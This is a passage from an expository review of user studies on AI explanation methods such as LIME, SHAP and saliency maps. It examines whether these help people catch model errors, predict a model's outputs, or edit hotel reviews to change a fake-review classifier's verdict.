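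The confidence score was also quite informative already, which left less for the highlights to add. Seven of the eight errors in each set fell among the 25 reviews on which the classifier was less confident, so someone who looked only at the score could learn that the classifier was wrong on 28% of that half and 4% of the other. To improve on this, the highlights would have to help people distinguish the seven errors from the 18 correct answers in the less confident half.

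When the classifier was unsure, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both answers, so that a reader might notice, for example, that a review that opened with praise ended in disappointment. People followed the unsure answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One reason may be that people became equally suspicious of every uncertain answer. With the 25 uncertain answers counted at the start of this section, they would lose more on the 18 correct ones than they would gain on the seven errors. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by one of the researchers did not help significantly either.

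Average accuracy can hide this in other studies too. In an experiment described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The maps may have had no effect, or they may have made the surgeons accept more of the AI's predictions, both right and wrong. If a model is right 85% of the time, accepting two percentage points more of its correct outputs and ten points more of its wrong ones would barely change people's accuracy.

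Giving people more information about a model can make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. They varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its internals, and they measured error detection as one of three outcomes. Visible coefficients are a global explanation, although a user could multiply them by an apartment's features to get something like a local attribution. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas report that transparency hindered people from detecting the model's errors, and they connect this result with other research on cognitive overload.

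### Replacing the real attribution with a fake one

If people use the information an attribution gives about a prediction, replacing it with nonsense should change their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues saw no such change among their three fraud analysts. Chu and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,058 crowdworkers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. The task suited the question because people and the model were both mediocre at it and often disagreed.

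Everyone who saw a prediction saw one from the same model, but the saliency maps differed. One group saw real integrated-gradients maps, which mostly marked eyes, wrinkles and mouths. Another saw maps from a second model, which Chu and colleagues had trained on pictures whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so the maps often marked the wall behind the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture.

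| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and map from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction helped people, but adding any of the maps made no significant further difference. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the model's. Faulty and random maps did not significantly reduce that trust, even when the prediction was inaccurate. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. Some participants noticed a problem but still followed the model. One wrote that it did a poor job of recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it."

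That participant's reasoning was sound. The predictions were equally good whichever map came with them, so distrusting the model because of a random map would have been a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that people paid little attention to the maps' content, but not that they would have missed a flaw that affected the predictions. It also doesn't rule out small effects. Chu and colleagues planned the experiment to detect differences of a year or more, and the errors with real and random maps differed by 0.7 years in the expected direction. When the model was introduced as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot and no map, the average error was the same as with the real maps.

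Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, found that comparison with a placebo can also change how impressive a positive result looks. Their 796 crowdworkers compared two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance from SHAP, from ridge or lasso linear regression, or from a random number generator, which served as the placebo.

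With the larger of two feature sets, people who saw SHAP charts chose correctly 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for a placebo group who saw random charts and 50% expected from guessing. Dinu and colleagues think the placebo group may have chosen whichever model showed the smaller error on the example in front of them, although the instructions told them not to. That rule gives the right answer in six of the ten examples. If they did follow it, SHAP added only about nine points. People who saw the ridge regression's real importances scored 46.7%, well below the placebo group. With the smaller feature set, SHAP's advantage over the placebo was only three points.

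Choosing between two models is different from catching a model's error on a single case, so this is indirect evidence about overreliance. SHAP did better than the placebo and ridge did worse, which suggests that the content of an attribution can matter. But each method's usefulness changed with the set of features, and differences between the ten examples affected people's answers more than almost anything else Dinu and colleagues measured.

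### When is it worth checking?

Researchers often put overreliance down to cognitive biases or to an explanation making people trust the model too much. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that it is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and most experiments have used explanations that take about as much effort to check as the task takes to do. We can put the argument roughly as an inequality. A person checks when

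$$q \, r \, b > c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model is wrong, $r$ is the chance that checking will expose the error, $b$ is the value of correcting it, and $c$ is the effort of checking.

To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Showing the path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where finding the exit without help took effort, but had no measurable effect on overreliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares.

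They then made the explanation easier or harder to check without changing its information. When they wrote the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied more than when it was drawn, and about as much as with no explanation. When the drawn path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. Overreliance was also lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. At a 20% error rate, a check that always exposes the error is worth 10 cents on average with the higher bonus and 0.2 cents with the lower one.

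These experiments show that people can use explanations to catch errors, but the explanations were not attributions. A path through a maze is a proposed solution, and Vasconcelos and colleagues ensured that every wrong path contained a visible mistake, so $r$ was close to 1. A saliency map on a hotel review is also quick to look at, but it rarely shows whether the review is fake, so $c$ and $r$ are both low. Making the map even easier to read would not help much.

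Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that showing how the model reached its answer usually doesn't do this. The same highlighting can work in one task and fail in another. If a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence of a trusted biography that says so, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic opening, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may turn negative.

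On this view, attributions can fail even when they are completely faithful. If the model is wrong for a reason that looks credible, the attribution makes the mistake more convincing. If the model is right for a bad reason, a user who notices this may reject a correct answer. An unfaithful explanation, however, could help with a single decision if it happened to point the user to conclusive evidence.

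Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 experimental results. By my count, 20 involve attributions or other displays of feature importance, including Wang and Yin's 2021 experiments on predicting reoffending and forest cover. Fok and Weld judge that none of these displays let people verify the AI's predictions. None of the displays clearly made people with AI more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone. The five clear successes in the table used written rationales or paths through mazes.

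I would not put much weight on the count. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, when the results were already known. The table also lists Alufaisan and colleagues' rules as feature importance. Requiring a person with AI help to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone is a demanding standard, since an attribution could halve overreliance and still leave people less accurate than a much better model. Part of the theory is also close to true by definition, because anyone who can verify an answer can catch a wrong one. The theory needs evidence for its claim that attributions seldom make verification possible.

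Senoner and colleagues' experiments, published the following year, are a useful test because the factory workers could compare a highlighted spot with a faultless board. As the theory predicts, the heatmaps helped them overrule more of the model's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct scores. This is the best evidence so far that a heatmap can help people tell a model's mistakes from its correct outputs.

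Fok and Weld note that verification can work in only one direction. A path that goes through a wall is wrong, but it doesn't show that the maze has no exit. Similarly, a radiologist can examine a highlighted patch and see that it isn't a lesion, but she can't use the map to rule out a lesion elsewhere. This may be why the heatmaps in the X-ray study reduced false alarms but did not help the radiologists find more lesions.

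An attribution might also expose an error by marking something irrelevant. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and the map marks something outside the lung, the user has reason to doubt the diagnosis even without being able to verify it. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes works when the flaw is egregious. But Chu and colleagues' random maps had an egregious flaw, marking the background of a portrait, and they did not significantly reduce people's trust.

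*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) is a harder case for the theory. Its 136 participants answered questions about a source text with help from an AI that was right half the time. The correct answer was always in the text, so highlighting should have had a good chance of helping people check the AI. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, though two groups with no explanations scored higher than those with highlights made by people or by the conservative LRP method. Integrated gradients received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but the people who used it scored highest.

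Pafla and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse. The researchers acknowledge that part of this correlation may arise because the AI was wrong half the time, so distrusting it helped. The highlights may also have saved too little effort to help. Someone who has to read the passage anyway can check the answer without them, much as people in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment could solve a small maze without the path.

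Fok and Weld raise a separate objection to counting every accepted error as a failure. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI on a case it gets wrong, she has still used her best strategy. Following the classifier was also the best strategy for Lai and Tan's participants, who, if anything, followed it too seldom. But an employer who keeps a person in the loop to catch errors needs her to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which she can't do by always agreeing.

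### Do people read the explanation?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people can pay very little attention to explanations. In their study, 283 people each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Depending on their group, participants saw the suggestion alone or with feature importances, shown as highlighting on the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

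In the second round of the study, which used the bar charts and text, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to choose the plainly wrong option. They meant it to screen out careless participants, but 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check failed it. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

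They do not seem to have been careless about the task itself. Those who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, and accuracy rose from 65.5% on first choices to 72.3% on final ones. Always following the AI would have given an accuracy of 73.3%.

The longer formats held people's attention for longer, but they may have done more to make people agree with the AI than to help them judge its answers. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among people with no experience of AI who read the text version, the rates were 77% and 73%, so they switched much more often, and almost as often to a wrong answer as to a right one. People with experience of AI did better with the text, at 51% and 37%, but with bar charts they switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones.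 Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance. The text and bar charts also came from a different AI system than the highlighting did, so format may not be the only cause.

Highlights can also lead people to read less of the text they are judging. In Bansal and colleagues' study, about three in ten of the participants who judged beer or book reviews and mentioned using the explanations said the highlights helped them read faster. When the classifier is wrong, the evidence against its answer is likely to be in the part people skip, so highlights could increase overreliance without making the classifier seem more trustworthy.

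Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction appeared on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This is a reasonable way to save effort, since an answer is less likely to be wrong when the person and the AI agree on it than when they disagree. But it means people correct almost none of the errors they share with the AI. Participants dropped an answer that the AI had agreed with in only 0.68% of cases.

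## Can people predict the model after the attributions are taken away?

Suppose our moderator has judged a few hundred hotel reviews with the classifier's verdicts and highlights beside them. Her employer then switches both off and asks her to guess the classifier's verdicts on new reviews. If she guesses well, she has learned something about the classifier, but she may have learned it from the verdicts alone, since people who see enough inputs with their outputs start to notice patterns. To find out what the highlights taught her, an experimenter needs to compare her with a second moderator who studied the same reviews and verdicts without highlights.

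### How much do examples teach on their own?

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict a neural network that answers questions about photographs. Each crowdworker got one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer from a list of 1,000.

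Workers who got no feedback during training picked the network's exact answer 21% of the time, while those who saw its real answer after each training guess did so 51% of the time. Always choosing the network's most common answer to the question would have scored 31%, so the workers with feedback had learned more than which answer came up most. Feedback also raised workers' accuracy in predicting whether the network would be right, from 63% to 76%. With feedback, they could discover, for example, that the network answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and that it was bad at counting.

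Adding explanations to feedback had no detectable effect. Some workers saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, others saw maps of the network's attention (the weight it gives to each region of the photograph and each word of the question), and others saw a bar chart of its confidence in its top five answers, with the answers hidden. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed these explanations throughout, only at the test, or only during training. In the training-only version, workers took the test without explanations, and those who had studied with them did not differ significantly from those who had studied with feedback alone.

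The heatmaps did contain information about the network's failures. A small neural network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted with 73% accuracy whether the answer would be right, compared with 65% for one that received general image features instead of the map. But these networks trained on far more than 50 examples, and someone who has seen a few dozen heatmaps may not notice patterns that show up over thousands. The researchers had named the network Vicki, and one worker complained that looking at the right spot "doesn't always mean she will guess correctly". When the researchers piloted the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

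This null result is not very precise. The 280 workers were split across two tasks and several combinations of feedback and explanation, so most groups probably had 20 people or fewer. The study would probably have detected an effect as large as that of feedback, but it could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

### Sixteen examples, studied twice

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second run with different data and a different explanation method, for a total of 39 runs and 2,166 predictions. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year.

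In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the network's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations added and predicted the network's output on the same new inputs again. They could not see the examples while predicting. The network was wrong on half of the new inputs.

In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output on edited inputs, first without explanations and then while they could see an explanation for the original input. Half of the edits changed the output.

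The five explanation methods included LIME and the anchor rules that Alufaisan and colleagues used. A third, "prototype", showed the most similar case from a stored set, along with scores for the features that made it similar. A fourth, "decision boundary", showed a series of edits that would flip the output, and the fifth was a composite of the other four. Only LIME consists purely of feature scores.

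The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students received explanations. Each result appears twice, once grouped by type of data and once by type of test. Asterisks mark changes significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
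| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME's gain in this experiment was 11.25 points on tabular data (p = .014), the result people usually take from it, and 0.99 points on text (p = .834). Both figures pool forward tests with counterfactual tests, where the explanation was still on the screen, so neither measures how well students predicted the network after the LIME scores were gone.

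Hase and Bansal write that LIME improved results on both forward and counterfactual tests with tabular data, but they give no separate figure for the forward tests, and it can't be calculated from the published totals. If the groups were about equal in size, the totals would fit a forward gain of 11 points on tabular data and none on text. They would also fit a forward gain of about 5 points on each, with a counterfactual gain of 17 points on tabular data and a loss of 5 on text. The closest published figure is LIME's gain of 5.7 points on forward tests with tabular and text data combined (p = .197, 95% interval from about −3 to 15).

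The last two columns bear more directly on whether people learn. Averaged over the five methods, accuracy rose by about 6 points when people could see the explanation and by 0.2 points when they could not. We would expect this if explanations mostly help people reason about the case in front of them. But the two tests differ in other ways, and nearly all the intervals include both a sizeable gain and no gain. LIME is also an exception, since its gain was about the same on both tests.

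The significant results also warrant caution. The 39 runs were split among ten combinations of method and data, about four runs each, so one or two unusually quick students could have produced much of LIME's gain on tabular data. If no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. The standard correction for ten comparisons requires p < .005, which LIME's result does not meet.

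The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did", but higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct answers on the counterfactual test. On text, the difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The composite was among the best-rated methods in both domains but had no clear effect on accuracy.

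One of the film-review items suggests why LIME might do worse on text. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative after an edit replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words but given each a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. A student who relied on these numbers would have expected the sentence to stay positive. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct, and none of the methods improved on the students' earlier accuracy.

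### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The strongest evidence that attributions do teach people about a model comes from Colin and colleagues. Of 1,150 crowdworkers, 723 passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and some catch questions. Each person worked with one of three image classifiers and either one kind of heatmap or none, with about 30 people per group. They studied five images with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels on seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new images each time, so they had studied 15 examples by the last test.

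The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves whose overall shapes are too similar to tell them apart by shape alone. The third was a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People had to predict when it would output "red fox" and when "kit fox", two labels it often confuses.

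These are the percentages of correct predictions in the third and last test:

| Heatmap during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Uninformative | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradients | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradients times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
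| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. The uninformative heatmap marked regions that stand out visually, regardless of which regions the classifier had used.

On the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points. As a ratio to the accuracy of people without heatmaps, that is

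$$\text{Utility-}15 = \frac{84.1}{62.9} \approx 1.34.$$

Colin and colleagues also combine the ratios from the three tests into one score, the area under the curve of Utility-K. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad scored significantly higher than no heatmap. After five examples, the Grad-CAM group was already at 77.6%, while the group without heatmaps was at 55.7%. The uninformative heatmap produced no gain, so seeing a colourful picture doesn't by itself explain the result.

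On the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did significantly better than no heatmap over the three tests together. The best ratio in the last test was only 1.10, but this understates the gains, because the group without heatmaps was already 78.6% accurate and even perfect predictions would have given a ratio of only 1.27. SmoothGrad removed about 36% of the errors that people made without heatmaps, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves.

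No method helped significantly on the foxes. People also seemed to learn little from the examples themselves, as those without heatmaps scored 58.8% in both the first test and the last. The network had misclassified half of the fox images, and its errors may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures.

Colin and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a classifier but not which property of that part mattered. If the heatmap marks the snow behind a wolf, the viewer more or less knows the rule. If it marks the ears of a fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to their length, their colour or the shape of their tips. To test this idea, they compared the highlighted regions of the two classes, using a measure that approximates human judgments of visual similarity. The more alike those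 regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. Differences in the heatmaps' faithfulness, as scored by a standard automatic measure, did not explain the failure on the foxes.

This explanation is plausible, but three classifiers are a small sample for testing it. The six methods' similarity scores on the foxes all come from the same pair of animals, and the foxes differ from the other two tasks in several ways besides similarity. A better test would use equally simple classifier rules and vary only whether a rule's location reveals what the rule is.

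The explanation also fits Hase and Bansal's results fairly well. Every census record has the same columns, so a student who sees a LIME score for a column in one record knows where to look in the next, and the value there is a plain number or category. The words that matter in one film review may not appear in any of the others. A heatmap over snow and a score for a table column both point to something people can recognise when it comes up again. But the explanation came after the two results it explains, and LIME's gain on tabular data may not be real.

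The heatmaps may not have been completely removed during the test. To keep memory from affecting the results, Colin and colleagues let people look back at the session's five training images. If those images kept their heatmaps, people could still consult attributions, though not for the image they were judging. The test would then fairly measure whether people can work out a rule from attributions and apply it to a new case, but it would be a weaker test of whether they remember anything about the model once the attributions are gone.

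### Keeping the explained examples in view

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, deliberately left the examples and their maps on the screen while participants made their predictions. The 64 participants, all with technical backgrounds, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new images. Beside each image they saw 12 similar examples. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three and found one that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each example, but never for the image they were judging. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

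People with maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = .045). The difference of 5.6 points is less than one image out of 14, and its 95% interval is about 0 to 11 points. The gain was small even though everyone could look at the examples throughout and didn't have to remember anything.

The maps had a much greater effect on what people said about the network. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked which features it was sensitive to. Among people with maps, 84% of answers named something a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 55% among people without maps, who more often mentioned the background and colours. The maps taught people which parts of the animal to talk about, but this barely helped them predict the output. A horse's legs might affect the network's score without being enough for it to detect a horse, and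 a map doesn't show how much the score would fall if they were missing.

Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted that it would be correct in 67% of cases, but it was correct on only 6 of the 14 images (43%). Anyone who had answered "yes, it will detect the animal" every time would have scored 71%, better than either group, because the network said yes on 10 of the images. Participants could not have known this, but it shows how much a wrong guess about the network's general accuracy can lower a score. The maps were least useful when the network had missed an animal, because they then marked very little and a heatmap cannot mark evidence that the network failed to find.

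*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), which compared LIME with SHAP, also kept the explained examples beside the questions. The 46 participants worked in machine learning or data science. They saw explanations for apartments that a network had put in a low, medium or high price class, then predicted the network's output for two other apartments, both of which it had misclassified. Jalali and colleagues replaced the feature names with codes such as "F1" because people in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates.

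LIME users predicted the network's class correctly in 20 of 48 cases and SHAP users in 15 of 44, not far from the one in three expected from guessing. About three-quarters of the participants said the explanations did not give them enough information to predict a new case. The participants then saw explanations of more apartments, including some the network had misclassified, and their accuracy rose to 31 of 48 with LIME and 23 of 44 with SHAP.

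The rise may mean that people learn more from attributions of a model's mistakes and borderline cases than from attributions of its confident successes. But people answered the same questions about the same two test apartments both times, so some of the improvement probably came from having a second try. There was also no group without explanations, so the experiment compares two attribution methods but doesn't show whether either taught people more than the examples alone would have.

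### Could the designs have hidden or created an effect?

The most obvious worry about Hase and Bansal's forward test is that students may have improved through practice, since no group went through both rounds without explanations. But practice should make explanations look more useful than they are, so it can't explain why some methods failed. It doesn't seem to have helped much anyway. With the four methods other than LIME, students' accuracy on the forward tests fell by an average of about one point between the two rounds, though those explanations could have confused students enough to offset a gain from practice.

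Hase and Bansal described their experiment as the first to compare explained examples with the same examples unexplained. Chandrasekaran and colleagues seem to have made much the same comparison two years earlier with their training-only groups. They used different people in each group, so practice was not a problem, and they also found no benefit. The two designs have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that their results agree, at least for the methods other than LIME.

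Prior guesses are harder to control for. On the huskies and the foxes, Colin and colleagues showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels, so knowing the animals was no help in predicting the classifier. They did not control for prior knowledge on the leaves because they expected crowdworkers to know nothing about botany. But even with no prior knowledge, someone who learned from the heatmaps to tell the two leaf families apart would also predict the labels well if the classifier was usually right. The gain on the leaves could therefore reflect task knowledge as much as understanding of the model. Task knowledge can't explain the gain on the huskies and wolves, because a person who only knew the animals would have scored 50%.

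Most of these experiments also gave people very little time to learn from attributions. People studied 15 or 16 explained examples in the two experiments that found some benefit, and 50 in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment. Five examples can be enough to learn one simple rule, like the one about snow, but a network that combines dozens of weak cues could take hundreds. A null result after 16 examples is therefore weak evidence about someone who uses such a network every day. However, people in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment learned a good deal from feedback with a single question and 50 photographs, so a lack of time can't fully explain why the heatmaps made no visible contribution.

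How people receive the explanations may also matter. Mindlin and colleagues gave 200 people with no special training either a written report containing all the explanations of an income classifier's outputs or an interface where they could choose questions and read the answers one at a time. After the explanations were taken away, the people who had asked questions predicted the classifier's outputs significantly better than those who had read the report (p < .004). This is evidence that people can learn more or less from the same material depending on what they do with it, and it fits Williams and Lombrozo's finding that people discover more rules when they have to explain things for themselves. In most of the other experiments, people only looked at finished heatmaps. The result is not evidence that people learn from attributions, though, because both groups received explanations and LIME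 supplied only one of several kinds of answer.

### Nobody came back the next day

None of these studies reports testing people's understanding of the model after a delay. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers took about 10 minutes to predict whether the network would be right and 24 to predict its exact answers, and Jalali and colleagues' sessions lasted about an hour. Alqaraawi and colleagues planned sessions of no more than 40 minutes to avoid tiring people, but recommended that future studies last several days or weeks so that users could explore more of a model's behaviour.

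The results of a delayed test are hard to predict. The rule that the model predicts "wolf" when there is snow is easy to remember, and people who worked it out from Grad-CAM might still know it a week later. People who had studied the same pictures without heatmaps would remember them only vaguely, so the advantage of the heatmaps could grow. A student who had learned from LIME roughly how much five columns of a census record matter would have more to remember, and so might forget more.

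A delayed test after a single short session would also not match the moderator's situation. She sees new highlights every working day, so she may relearn each morning what she forgot overnight, and a false belief about the classifier could persist in the same way. To measure what she has learned, her employer would have to give one group of moderators highlights and another only verdicts, let both work for some weeks, and then ask everyone to predict the classifier's verdicts on new reviews from the text alone.

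## Does skill at changing the model's output survive when the highlights go?

Attributions might teach people to change a model's output even if they don't teach them to predict it. To predict whether a classifier will label a hotel review fake, a moderator has to weigh everything in the review that pushes either way, but she can lower the classifier's confidence by knowing only a few words that push in one direction. A moderator would seldom want to edit reviews like this, though someone who sells fake ones would.

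Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested this with 173 crowdworkers and two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and turns the total into a probability, and the other was BERT, a neural language model that they trained further on the reviews. The logistic regression was right on 87.8% of reviews and BERT on 89.8%. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because people are right only about 60% of the time, so participants would have few beliefs of their own to confuse with the model's behaviour.

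### Three minutes to change a verdict

Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they first guessed the model's output. They then saw the output and the model's confidence in it, and had three minutes to edit the review to lower that confidence. Editing ended early if the output flipped. On training reviews, most groups also saw highlights on the words, which updated as they typed, but no group saw highlights on test reviews.

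In an example from Arora and colleagues, the model classified a complaint about a dusty room as fake, and the highlights link the words "My" and "family" to that output. Changing "looked nice" to "were nice" lowered the model's confidence by only 1.3 points, to 96.8%. The highlights suggest that leaving out the family would be a better edit.

Participants' edited reviews had to describe the same experience of the hotel as the originals. Otherwise, a participant could have flipped every output by pasting in a different review. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not invent unfriendly staff. Arora and colleagues rejected submissions that deleted half of the original words or rewrote nearly everything, then read the rest for violations.

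If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its original label $y$ for the text $x$, an edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ reduces the model's confidence by

$$P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x'),$$

and it flips the output if $P(y \mid x')$ falls below 0.5. The reduction is the more sensitive measure, because it gives credit for an edit that takes the model from 98% to 60%.

To estimate the effect of an explanation, Arora and colleagues fitted the regression

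$$y_{\text{target}} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{treatment}}\,x_{\text{treatment}} + \alpha_{\text{cohort}}\,x_{\text{cohort}},$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ is one of the outcomes and $\beta_{\text{treatment}}$ is the gain over people who never saw highlights. The last term adjusts for the five cohorts into which they divided participants. Everyone had the same training reviews, but the test reviews differed from cohort to cohort, so the results don't depend on ten particular reviews.

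On both training and test reviews, the model's output and confidence updated three seconds after the latest edit, so participants could still work out attributions by hand during the test, deleting one word at a time and reading off its omission score. But this was slow, and people made 7.5 edits per review on average, enough to try only a handful of words. The test therefore measures whether someone who has studied highlights has a better idea of which edits to try.

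The control groups had the same live feedback and made the same kinds of edits, but without highlights. This is a harder test than most simulation experiments, because the highlights had to teach people something they couldn't learn from seeing the model's responses to about 225 texts.

### Integrated gradients helped, then stopped helping

These are the results for BERT. All numbers are percentages or percentage points, and each row is a group of about 25 people.

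| Shown in training | Flipped in training | Flipped at test | Confidence cut in training | Confidence cut at test | Outputs guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 15.0 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| LIME | 14.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 56.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 56.6 |
| Highlights from a linear imitation | 32.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 60.5 |
| The same highlights and a word list | 40.6 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 23.6 | 55.7 |

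People who saw integrated gradients highlights flipped 23.6% of BERT's outputs, compared with 15.0% for people who saw no highlights. On the test reviews, where neither group had highlights, the two groups were almost level, at 13.6% and 12.4%. We would expect this pattern if people used the highlights to decide what to change in the current review but learned little they could use on later ones.

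LIME did not help in either phase, apparently because people followed its highlights to words that made little difference. In the LIME group, 57% of first deletions and 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, the highest rates in the experiment. Random editing would have produced a rate of about 20%. But editing the words LIME highlighted did less to lower BERT's confidence than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation. Since LIME did not help to begin with, its test result is weak evidence about whether help lasts.

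No explanation made people significantly better at guessing the outputs of either model. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, because their participants could query the model as well as look at examples. That seems right, but the intervals allow for gains of several points, up to 5.4 for LIME and 8.8 for the linear imitation's highlights. The guessing score also pools all 30 reviews, including the first, which participants guessed before they had seen any highlights. If people learned slowly, the average would understate how well they could predict the model by the end.

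### Reducing BERT to forty words

The explanation that lasted best did not come from looking inside BERT or from altering one review at a time. Arora and colleagues built a much simpler model that imitated BERT and showed people what that model had learned. They proceeded in these steps:

1. They collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, because the original set of 1,600 was small.
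2. They ran BERT on each new review and recorded its output. They did not need to know whether the review was genuine, since they wanted to copy BERT's verdicts, mistakes included.
3. They trained a linear model, the "student", to reproduce those outputs from the words in the reviews.
4. They coloured the words of each training review by the student's coefficients. One group of participants saw only this.
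5. For another group, they added a list of the 20 words with the largest coefficients in each direction, 40 words in all. They called these words global cues.

If positive scores mean "fake", the student's score for a review is

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{w} c_w x_w,$$

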